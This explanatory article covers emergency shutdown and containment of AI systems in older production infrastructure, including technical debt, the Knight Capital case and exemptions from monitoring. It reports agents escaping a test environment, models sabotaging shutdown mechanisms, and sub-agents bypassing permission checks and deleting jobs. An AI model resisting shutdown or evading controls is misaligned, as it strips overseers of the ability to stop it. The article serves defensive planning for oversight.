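# Emergency Shutdown and Containment of AI Systems in Legacy Production Infrastructure

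## What it means to stop an AI system in production

Emergency shutdown of an AI system means ending its activity at short notice, usually because it has begun to do harm or somebody fears that it will. The press often calls the mechanism a kill switch. Companies now use AI models for tasks such as editing customer records or approving payments. A model is a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces an output, such as a sentence, a score or a request to use other software. It cannot act on its outputs by itself. An AI-enabled system is the model together with the software, credentials, data and connected services through which its outputs take effect. A path is any route by which an output becomes an action or a decision. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools, look at the result and act again.

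Staff can stop an AI system only on the paths they know about. An organisation with old code, purchased companies and half-forgotten trials may have many others.

### The parts of an AI-enabled system

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a retailer uses a model to handle refund requests. A customer complains, and the retailer's software sends the complaint and the order history to the model. The model returns a request to refund 50 dollars, and the software forwards it to a payment service, which issues the refund.

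| Part | What it does here | What can go on after the model is off |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the complaint and proposes a refund | Nothing from this copy, though the software may turn to a backup model |
| Serving endpoint | The network address at which software reaches the model | A second endpoint may serve other applications |
| Surrounding software | Assembles the request, reads the answer, calls the tools | Retries, stored answers, default decisions |
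| Tools | Payment service, email, customer database | They complete the calls they have already received |
| Credentials | Keys with which the software logs in to the tools | They stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Queues | Approved refunds waiting for payment | They pay out whatever is waiting |
| Scheduled jobs | A nightly run that settles the day's refunds | They start at the usual hour |
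| Downstream users | Finance reports, fraud checks, other models that read the refund records | They go on relying on wrong records |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. That program is conventional software, so whoever has to stop the system can use conventional measures on it, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. Switching off the model does little to stop work in progress, because the program already has the requests and will carry them out.

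Agents leave more behind when they are stopped. By then, according to Lu (*Safe AI Evaluation*, 2026), an agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or launched a program that runs independently. Instructions it saved and settings it changed can affect other software after the run has ended. Stopping the agent can also trigger a program that is set to act when the agent's regular signal stops. Lu writes about test environments, where evaluators can record everything an agent launches. A production system that grew over many years may well lack such records, and Lu notes that without them it is harder to stop only the affected work.

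Residual actions are those that still take effect after the order to stop. For example, an opinion article in Gulf News (2026) explains that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, so staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to halt. The article also reports August 2026 advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, so ending the agent's own processes may not be enough.

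Undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, are the hardest part to see. Joint guidance from May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions, and in the scenario an attacker exploits this trust. The same reliance causes a different problem in a shutdown, when some systems lose an input they need and others keep working from the agent's earlier mistakes.

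### Stopping, containing, restricting and rolling back

Stopping a system means ending its activity on a path. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist and antisemitic output, and the company stopped it by taking it offline within a day.

Containment limits what a system can reach or change, whether or not it is still running. Lu gives the example of an agent that escapes an inner test environment but remains inside a controlled outer one, where evaluators may let it continue so they can see what it tries next. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for catastrophic cases, Gruetzemacher (2026) also accepts that a contained system may survive for a time, but warns that anyone who relaxes containment before removing the threat is back where they started.

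Restriction is a milder form of containment, in which the system stays in service with fewer powers. The refund model might keep reading complaints and drafting replies while a person approves each payment. Restriction works only if the controls can separate what should be blocked from what should be allowed. On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which turned the restriction into a full stop. Anthropic then trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order, and restored access in stages, ending on 1 July.

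Rollback returns a system to an earlier version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* that the rollback was complete for free users but not for paying ones. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the rollback took 24 hours. Although OpenAI controlled the model and had a good version to return to, it took about three days to begin the rollback and another to finish it, and the rollback could not recall advice that users had already received.

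*MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents while they run, arranges containment measures in steps of increasing severity and reserves emergency termination for critical violations that milder steps have failed to contain. This approach can avoid an abrupt halt, which can destroy legitimate work and disrupt other agents that depend on the halted one, but the harm continues during every step that fails.

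### Where the time goes

Time to containment runs from the first harmful action to the moment when no path still carries harmful actions. Its parts are:

time to containment = detecting + deciding + locating the paths + acting on them + verifying

The sum holds only if the parts happen one after another. Staff can do some of the parts at the same time, and they can do most of the locating before anything goes wrong.

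Problems seem to take longer to detect in AI systems than in other software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which draws on incidents at Microsoft, found that people rather than automated monitors noticed 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Mitigation took an average of 1.12 time units, compared with 0.65, partly because many incidents went to the wrong team first. Most of these incidents were performance and deployment failures, so they provide little direct evidence about harmful actions, which may be harder to detect. For example, a wrong but well-formed refund would probably be harder to notice than a slow server.

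The decision to stop an AI system can be delayed indefinitely. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop of any kind in 972 of them, about 80%. In 340 of those, a means of stopping was available and nobody used it; in the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the authority was missing. These findings call for some caution because the database holds only publicly reported cases, and the two language models that coded them agreed on feasibility only about 60% of the time before Perez settled the differences. One way to limit delay is to make the pause automatic unless somebody objects in time. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule does not address slow detection, because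 the 30 minutes begin only when responders are paged.

Stopping an AI system means finding and closing every queue, job, account and copy through which it acts, and a shutdown that looks complete may miss something. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of software that checks a permission once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored answer. Staff could withdraw the permission and see no change. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, raise a similar problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, down the whole chain of delegation. Older systems may not have this feature.

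Verifying means checking that the activity has ended. Lu recommends an independent verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. If the first action closed every path, the check only confirms containment. Otherwise, harm continues on any missed path until the check finds it, and staff must go back to locating.

### How delay turns into harm

When harmful actions occur at a steady rate and each does about the same damage, total harm is roughly the rate multiplied by the time. If they occur through several paths, total harm is the sum of the harm from each path, calculated the same way.

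Suppose that the refund system issues 40 wrong refunds an hour, 30 through customer chat and 10 through a retry job that nobody has listed. Staff take three hours to detect the problem, half an hour to decide, two hours to locate the chat path and half an hour to act, so they close that path six hours after the errors begin. During verification they find the retry job, which they close at the eighth hour. By then the system has issued 30 × 6 + 10 × 8 = 260 wrong refunds, or 13,000 dollars at 50 dollars each. An instantaneous switch would have eliminated the half-hour of acting and prevented 20 of those refunds. A current list of paths that included the retry job would have prevented 100, because staff could have closed both paths at the fourth hour.

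The multiplication fails when a single action does most of the damage. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, stopping it quickly afterwards does not reduce the loss. Only a control applied before the deletion, such as human approval, could have helped. Lu similarly points out that shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has already been sent out.

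Multiplying the hourly rate of wrong actions by the hours until shutdown also underestimates the harm from delay when effects spread. The joint guidance describes agents that accept another agent's false output as true and pass it on. If wrong actions start at 40 an hour and the rate doubles every hour, six hours produce about 3,600 of them instead of 240, with roughly half in the last hour.

The formula leaves out the harm caused by the shutdown itself. A shutdown may disrupt critical services that rely on the model, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* observes. How severe the disruption is depends on the fallback (the people, fixed rules or earlier model that take over while the AI is off).

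### Five obstacles to a quick stop

Five features of older organisations lengthen particular parts of the time. The pairings follow from the definitions and are tendencies, not measurements.

- A legacy system is an older system still in use that current staff cannot easily change, test or replace. It mostly lengthens acting, because nobody is sure how to switch off one function without breaking others.
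- A temporary fix is a change that someone made to solve an urgent problem and meant to replace later. It lengthens locating, since it often appears on no diagram.
- A promoted experiment is a trial pipeline on which real users or processes came to depend without a production review. It lengthens detecting, if its builders never set up alarms for live use, and deciding, if nobody owns it.
- An exception is permission for a system, team or person to be outside a control that applies to others. It lengthens acting, because the stop control passes the exempt system by, and verifying, because a central console can report success while that system runs on.
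- An acquired system is one that arrived with a company the organisation bought. It lengthens locating, and also acting where the administrators or suppliers who hold its credentials are outside the buyer's usual chain of command.

### Stopping one's own use and stopping a model everywhere

A deployer, the organisation that uses a model, needs to end the model's effects in its own business. It can do much of this without the developer's help by revoking its own credentials and closing its own connections. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security similarly advises IT teams to manage the agents they control and keep outside agents from abusing their environment.

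To stop a model everywhere, a developer has to reach every copy. That is feasible while the copies run on servers it controls, as the June 2026 withdrawal showed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward if the systems are contained in data centres. Otherwise somebody must find the copies and keep them from spreading. Rebholz considers a universal off switch nearly impossible today and compares the task to shutting down the internet.

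Perez argues that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each halt part of an agentic system, but that none can halt all of it. If the developer withdraws a model, a retailer's systems will still pay refunds that were already approved and queued. If the retailer disconnects from the model instead, the model keeps serving other customers.

### Error and evasion

Most of these systems fail through error or misconfiguration, such as a wrong threshold, an overly broad permission or a job that runs twice. Agents can also fail less noticeably, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they do something they shouldn't. Some agents obey too readily, as in a case Perez cites where an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

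Some recent agents have nevertheless worked around the limits on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez summarises, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Such tests are artificial. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour it covered.

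Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, which ends once the connection between systems is broken, and planned escalation against a system that adapts to each measure. An instruction to the model is a weak control in either case. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over a user's. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls it cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

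## Old code, temporary fixes and experiments that became production

A control that an agent cannot alter is of little use if some of the agent's actions never pass through it, which is probably the case in an organisation that has run software for twenty years. Software engineers call the cause technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the long-term burden of working quickly now. They mostly associate it with slower maintenance, but it also delays containment in an emergency, because harmful actions can take a path that nobody has listed through retired code, a temporary fix or an experiment promoted to production.

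### How a stop misses a path

Retired code can stay on a production server for years, ready to run. Suppose the retailer in the refund example replaced an earlier refund agent two years ago. Its programmers turned off the old agent with a feature flag, a setting that turns software behaviour on or off without installing new code. They left the code in place in case the new agent failed, and the old agent's key to the payment service still works. Only the flag now keeps the old agent's path to that service closed. The path can reopen if a programmer reuses the flag for something else, or if staff restore an old version of the software during an incident. Staff who list paths by looking at current traffic will not find the old agent, because it produces none.

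Agents can also go dormant halfway through a task, as when a coding agent waits hours or days for a test result or a reviewer's comment. Lee (2026) explains in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saves the idle agent's memory, running programs and files, shuts the machine down, and resumes the work when the result arrives. An emergency shutdown that ended only running processes would miss these saved sessions, which could resume later.

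A temporary fix usually creates a path around something slow or broken. Suppose the retailer sends its model calls through a gateway, a service that all such calls must pass through so that staff can log or block them. One December the gateway fails under holiday traffic, and an engineer gives the refund software a direct connection to the model supplier as a backup. The team repairs the gateway in January but leaves the direct connection, which does no visible damage. Months later the refunds go wrong. Staff block the refund system at the gateway, see its traffic there fall to zero and conclude that it has stopped. But the software has switched to the direct connection and is still running. A formally approved exception can have the same effect.

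A trial can become production without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an analyst writes a job that runs every night under her own account. It uses a model to score customers for likely fraud and saves the scores in a shared spreadsheet. The refund team begins to turn down customers with high scores, and another team copies the scores into its reports. The job has no off switch, because at first the analyst was its only user and could delete it herself. To stop it, staff have to learn that it exists, work out whose account it uses and cancel the nightly run. Even then, the old scores stay in the spreadsheet, and the refund team keeps using them to turn customers down until somebody tells it to stop.

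### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated trading software, which did not use machine learning, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock markets over 45 minutes, and the company lost more than 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those markets, describes the incident in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

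The trouble began in Knight's order router, which filled a customer's "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. The router's Power Peg function had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

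In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Technicians began installing it in stages on 27 July, and one failed to copy it to the last of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag therefore started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

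From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

Once it did, the eighth server began to send child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router did not receive that information. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block new orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades behind this position came from.

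Staff tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still connected to the markets. In one attempt they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg began running there too. In all, 212 customer orders turned into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions.

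The loss comes to roughly 10 million dollars for each minute of trading. Staff spent those minutes trying to find the cause, but they could have stopped the harm without knowing it by disconnecting the router from the markets. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars. *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (SEC, 2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under that rule.

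### What carries over to systems with a model

Rolling back an AI-enabled system could fail in almost the same way. A rollback restores old code, but the flags, queued requests and data may have changed since that code last ran. Before staff roll back the system, they need to know which retired functions the earlier version contains and whether today's settings would activate them. Otherwise, the retailer could remove a faulty refund agent and restore the previous one, whose payment key still works.

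Knight also shows the value of a check at the last point before actions take effect. The SEC faulted the company for having no adequate check there, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The retailer could put a similar check on its payment service. It would catch bad refunds from the current agent, the old agent and the direct connection, even if no one knew the last two existed. It would not help with the fraud scores, which take effect when an employee reads a spreadsheet.

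Dormant code that calls a supplier's model can become dangerous even if nobody in the organisation touches it, unlike Power Peg, which became dangerous because somebody moved the counter. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) points out that a prompt or tool call that worked reliably may behave differently after the supplier updates its model or safety policy. Testing the code on the day it is retired therefore gives little assurance about what it would do two years later.

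An AI failure could last longer than Knight's 45 minutes. Knight's mistakes appeared within minutes as positions worth billions of dollars. If an AI system unfairly rejects customers, they may not complain for weeks, and no account shows how many were rejected unfairly.

### Ideas from machine learning before agents

Three years after Knight's failure, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which described how similar problems build up around machine learning. They wrote from experience and did not measure how common the problems were. They had predictive models in mind, such as those that choose advertisements, but several of their ideas explain why AI is harder to stop cleanly than other software.

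Machine learning systems follow the principle that changing anything changes everything. A model combines its inputs, so a change to one can alter how much the others count. Changes to its settings, thresholds or selection of training data can have similar effects. Switching off one model can also change the behaviour of another that stays on, so staff who stop part of a system need to monitor the rest. For example, if a refund model uses a fraud score as an input and the score goes blank, the refund model may approve claims it would have refused the day before.

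The paper also gave an early account of undeclared consumers. A model's predictions often end up in files or logs that other systems can read, and without access controls nobody has to ask before using them. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers naturally use the most convenient signal, especially when they are working to a deadline. The team that copied the fraud scores into its reports did this. Engineers will keep doing so under deadline pressure, so an organisation has to check for undeclared consumers more than once.

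Pipeline jungles develop in the software that prepares data for a model. Each time a team finds a useful new source, it adds another step to collect, join or sample the data, often with an intermediate file. Each addition is reasonable on its own, but the result is hard to test and to repair after a failure. If staff stop the first step of the pipeline, later steps can still process the data left in the intermediate files.

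Dead experimental code accumulates because it is easy to add a trial as a branch inside the main production program. The programmer writes a condition, such as "if this flag is on, use the new method", and leaves everything else alone. Each independent on/off branch doubles the number of states the program can be in, so ten branches allow 1,024 states and twenty allow more than a million. Nobody can test them all or be sure what the program will do when someone changes a flag in a hurry.

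Sculley and colleagues use Knight as their example of this danger and attribute its loss, which they put at 465 million dollars, to "obsolete experimental codepaths". In the SEC's account, Power Peg was a function that Knight had used in production and then retired, so the case is better evidence about old code than about experiments. On promoted experiments, the paper warns that time pressure may lead a team to use a prototyping system as a production solution.

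### Debt in agents

Much of the work from 2026 uses argument to extend these ideas to agents. Hydari and colleagues define agentic technical debt as the liability that builds up when teams patch together prompts, memory, tool connections and controls faster than they can validate and govern them. They distinguish this debt from a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of supervising a system whose behaviour varies, which includes retries, monitoring and human review. An organisation can remove much of the debt by redesigning the system, but some of the tax will remain for as long as it runs agents.

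Hydari and colleagues give two examples that are relevant to shutdown. In a prompt cascade, a team keeps adding instructions to a prompt, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can edit it safely. These instructions are often temporary fixes, and someone who restores last month's prompt in an emergency removes any added since without noticing. Hydari and colleagues recommend moving some of these rules into ordinary software checks. The second example is a workflow that one of them observed at an insurer, where separate agents for car, home and life policies worked in sequence. Each handoff added delay and another place to fail, and changing one agent could mean validating the whole chain again. Stopping only the home-insurance agent would presumably create the same problem.

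That workflow is the paper's only field observation. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026), a companion paper by the same three authors, turns the two concepts into formulas and illustrates them with a simulated accounts-payable process. The simulation can help a manager decide what to count, but it does not measure how much debt real companies have.

In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 earlier studies. They sorted the debts described in those studies into 31 types and linked them to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. They treat undeclared consumers as a risk to the whole system, whereas earlier authors mostly saw them as a maintenance problem. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) maps 31 types of AI debt to the forms they take in agents and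 argues that autonomy, memory and tool use create new ways for debt to build up. Such classifications are useful checklists, but they don't show how often each type of debt occurs.

Lee makes a more practical argument on a personal blog. A team picks the runtime, the environment where an agent's code runs, because it is the easiest to connect to a prototype. When real users arrive, the team patches the runtime's weaknesses with retries and longer timeouts, and the agent's behaviour comes to depend on those patches. A year later, Lee writes, moving to a different runtime takes six months. If the first runtime had no good way to stop an agent, the organisation may have to operate without one for those six months.

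AI safety debt is a broader concept. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, defines it as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach that a system has and the one it needs. The paper is about frontier systems, the most capable models, and gives four reasons why such debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt:

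- Capabilities and contexts change unpredictably.
- Closing a gap may require an answer to an open scientific problem.
- The harm falls largely on third parties.
- Adversaries, and AI systems themselves, may exploit the gaps.

The first reason also applies to ordinary companies. A stop control that covered everything a refund agent could do last year has a gap as soon as someone gives the agent access to email, even if the control is unchanged. This argument also lacks measurements, but it is a good reason to review a stop control whenever the agent gains a tool.

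### How long temporary fixes last

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) searched 477 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "HACK: temporary workaround". A third of the projects used large language models (LLMs), a third used older machine learning and a third used neither. In the LLM projects, programmers eventually removed about half of these comments, and the median comment lasted 553 days. They removed the first such comment in a file only 4.2% of the time, the same rate as in the projects without machine learning.

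The LLM projects had some shortcuts of their own, including workarounds for features that a model supplier did not provide and repairs postponed until someone else updated a library. Of the shortcuts the researchers assigned to a stage of development, 30% concerned deployment and monitoring, where a stop control would normally belong. *PromptDebt* (2025), an earlier study of 93,142 Python files, found that prompt configuration was the main source of LLM-specific shortcuts. Someone who searches only the program code for temporary fixes may therefore miss many of them.

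The numbers are rough. Selvanayagam and colleagues used an automatic detector, and 44% of the 377 detections they checked by hand were not admissions of debt. Programmers sometimes leave a comment in place after they have done the work, which makes fixes appear to last longer than they do, and many fixes never get a comment. The paper also reports that the median LLM file went 1,144 days before its first admitted shortcut, which is longer than the roughly three years the LLM sample covers. The study makes it plausible that a temporary fix often lasts more than a year, but it does not measure how many fixes bypass a stop control, which an emergency planner would most want to know.

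### Remedies and what they cost

The case for the following remedies rests on Knight's failure and on engineering experience more than on measurement.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date on a flag or a temporary fix forces somebody to review it. Each flag or fix needs an owner, an expiry date and a consequence for passing that date. The mildest consequence is a reminder, which people ignore. A stricter one is to block the next software release until someone removes or renews the expired item. The strictest is to turn the item off automatically, which needs no one's attention but can break a service that still depends on it. If a fix has its own credentials, like the direct connection to the model supplier, it is probably best to let them expire during working hours, after a warning, so that engineers are available to repair any damage.

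Renewals take time as well. A company with 200 flags that each expire after 90 days has about 16 to review each week, and whoever approves the renewals will soon stop reading them. Harmless flags, such as one that changes the colour of a button, can have much later expiry dates. Some fixes depend on an outside event, like the library updates that programmers were waiting for in the GitHub projects. Nobody at the company knows when that will happen, so the expiry date should prompt a check on whether it has.

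Banning the reuse of old flags takes almost no effort. A new flag would probably not have triggered the old code on Knight's eighth server.

#### Deleting dead code

Deleting a code path removes it for good if the deletion reaches every server. Knight meant to delete Power Peg but missed one server, so deletion has to include comparing what each server runs with what it should run. Sculley and colleagues recommend reviewing experimental branches periodically, because often only a few are in use. They also want teams to reward deleting features as much as improving accuracy, since engineers otherwise get little credit for removing old code.

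It can be hard to tell whether old code is still in use. Sculley and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that introduces new product numbers while its model still relies on the old ones for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails. Similarly, a job that runs once a year looks unused for most of the year. It is safer to revoke the old code's credentials first, which limits the harm if something activates it. The code can then be disabled and left in place for a full business cycle before it is deleted.

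Waiting a year is slow, and the company can no longer quickly return to the old agent when the new one fails. A rollback can also bring back the deleted code, because earlier versions still contain it. The revoked credentials still protect the company in that case, unless someone restores them too.

#### A production review

Before anyone may depend on a trial, it must pass a production review. Reviewers should ask for demonstrations where they can, because a document can be wrong. When Knight reviewed its controls, its staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned or whether unused code on the servers needed a control. Their written description also left out important trading systems for months.

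| What reviewers check | What they accept as proof | Part of the time it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person and a deputy who have both agreed | Deciding |
| Alarms | A deliberate fault that reached the person on call | Detecting |
| Schedule and queues | A list that matches what the servers really run | Locating |
| Users | The name of every team that reads the output | Locating |
| Credentials | An account that only this pipeline uses | Acting |
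| Off setting | A trial stop, with the time it took and what kept running | Acting and verifying |

Each review takes up the time of experienced people, and an older organisation may have few of them. A review also goes out of date when the pipeline gains a new tool or a new group of users, so reviewers have to repeat some of the work.

Operators also need to keep test data out of production. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend exercise, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data to generate quotes when the market opened on Monday. The company lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons, and ten months later another system sent them.

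#### A required off setting

Every pipeline that passes the review should have an off switch that the person on call can use without the builder's help. The switch should refuse new work, cancel future runs and list any work still queued. It should be separate from the pipeline's own code, so that a fault in that code does not disable the switch too.

Designers have to decide whether the pipeline keeps running or halts when it cannot read the setting. If it keeps running, a network fault can make the stop useless, but if it halts, a failure of the settings service halts every pipeline at once. Halting seems right for payments. For product recommendations, the interruption may do more harm than the errors it prevents.

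An automatic trigger is faster than a person. Sculley and colleagues suggest limiting the number of actions a system may take, with limits wide enough to avoid false alarms. The retailer might pause refunds when they reach twice the usual number per hour. That rule would wrongly pause them after a big sale, and customers would wait while somebody checked. The retailer therefore has to keep enough trained people to process refunds by hand, which may be the largest cost of being able to turn the system off.

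#### A proxy in front of old code

Sometimes nobody can add an off setting to old code, because the source code is lost or no one dares to change it. Staff can then leave the code as it is and place a proxy between it and the tools it uses. A proxy is a service that receives the code's outgoing calls and forwards them until staff tell it to stop.

The proxy adds a short delay to each call and is one more component that can fail. It works only if the network blocks every other way out. Otherwise the old code may bypass it, as the refund software bypassed the gateway. When the proxy refuses a call, old code may retry endlessly or, worse, treat the missing answer as an approval, so engineers have to test the code with the proxy blocking calls. Once the proxy makes the old code tolerable, the budget for replacing that code also becomes harder to defend.

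### Whether reviews drive work out of sight

Engineers can fairly object to much of this, because a trial is useful when it is quick and a two-week review can take longer than the trial itself. A team that expects a slow answer may call its pipeline an experiment indefinitely, or run it under somebody's personal account, creating the hidden path that the review was supposed to prevent. This is quite likely, given what Sculley and colleagues say about engineers and deadlines.

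The way to reduce review delays is to review fewer trials. A trial that runs on test data, cannot write to production systems and uses credentials that expire after a month needs no review until another team wants to rely on it, because it will stop by itself if everyone forgets it. If a company starts 50 trials a year and each review takes two days, reviewing them all takes 100 working days. If other teams want to rely on only ten, reviewing those takes 20.

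The depth of the review can also vary. Hydari and colleagues propose three levels of autonomy for agents. Agents may take reversible, low-impact actions such as sorting support tickets on their own, and may make scheduled payments within registered limits, but need human authorisation to change production databases. Reviewers could use the same levels, with a short form for a ticket sorter and a full trial stop for any system that pays out money.

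Engineers are less likely to hide a pipeline behind a personal account if a standard template gives them a working account, logging and an off setting within minutes, because the personal account then saves no time. Important services can also block hidden pipelines. A payment service, for example, can accept only reviewed accounts. This check would not catch the analyst's spreadsheet, because her colleagues act on the scores themselves. In cases like hers, the organisation depends on people coming forward, which they are more likely to do if they face no penalty and can keep their pipeline running while they fix it. A deadline backed by a threat would give the owners of the riskiest pipelines the most reason to say nothing, because it would fall hardest on them.

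Some useful trials will still happen late or not at all. A review also leads teams to hide some work, though how much probably varies between organisations. Each organisation can estimate the amount by comparing the number of pipelines that teams declare with the number that turn up in searches and incidents. If the hidden share grows after the rules become stricter, the review is too slow or requires too much.

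## Exceptions, acquired systems and outside suppliers

An emergency stop can also fail on a known path. A team may have been exempted from the control, or the path may run through the systems of a newly acquired company or an outside supplier. Staff can find such a path within minutes and still have no way to close it.

### Permission to skip a control

Suppose the retailer's gateway adds a fifth of a second to every purchase, so the checkout team asks to connect its order-screening model directly to the model supplier. The head of security agrees. The team only needs a faster connection, but the exception also removes the gateway's logging and blocking. If the model later starts rejecting honest customers, a block at the gateway won't stop it, just as it didn't stop traffic on the refund software's forgotten backup connection.

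An exception for one person can also pass to the software that person starts, and then to whatever that software starts. Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's own models, describes such a case, and the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic did not log one employee's use of AI or cover that employee in its automated monitoring, which reviews activity after the event. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also outside the monitoring. Anthropic found out about the agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster.

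Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record.

Several gaps together caused the deletion. Monitoring might have caught the unchecked sub-agents, and they would not have been created if the instructions had been up to date. A reviewer could reasonably accept each gap on its own, so it is better to ask what one agent could do if every gap applied to it at once. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the skipped checks. Its monitoring still misses some employees and some use of the most sensitive clusters, according to a passage of the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

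### An exemption that reached 50,000 people

The Risk Report describes a second exemption, which lasted eleven months. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, programs that block a conversation if it seems to help someone make a biological weapon. A flag meant for internal use turned the classifiers off. Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where workers at outside vendors chat with its models and rate the conversations, carried that flag until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time. The flag also prevented any record of what the classifiers would have caught.

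Anthropic later had a model reread everything people had typed in those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic still concluded that similar gaps it did not know about were now more likely.

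This exemption began as an internal convenience and, without anyone needing to break a rule, grew to cover tens of thousands of outsiders because their traffic carried the same flag. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A monthly count of the people using the flag would probably have exposed the problem within weeks.

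An organisation that relaxes one control usually relies on another to make up for it, which auditors call a compensating control. In non-binding plans from October 2024 on its Responsible Scaling Policy page, Anthropic proposed to vet partners that needed adjusted safeguards and called this a compensating control. But vetting at the feedback vendors was weak. According to the Risk Report, as quoted by The Next Web, many of them could not have screened out even the lower of the two levels of chemical and biological threat that Anthropic tracks. Organisations therefore need to test a compensating control before relying on it.

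### A register of exceptions

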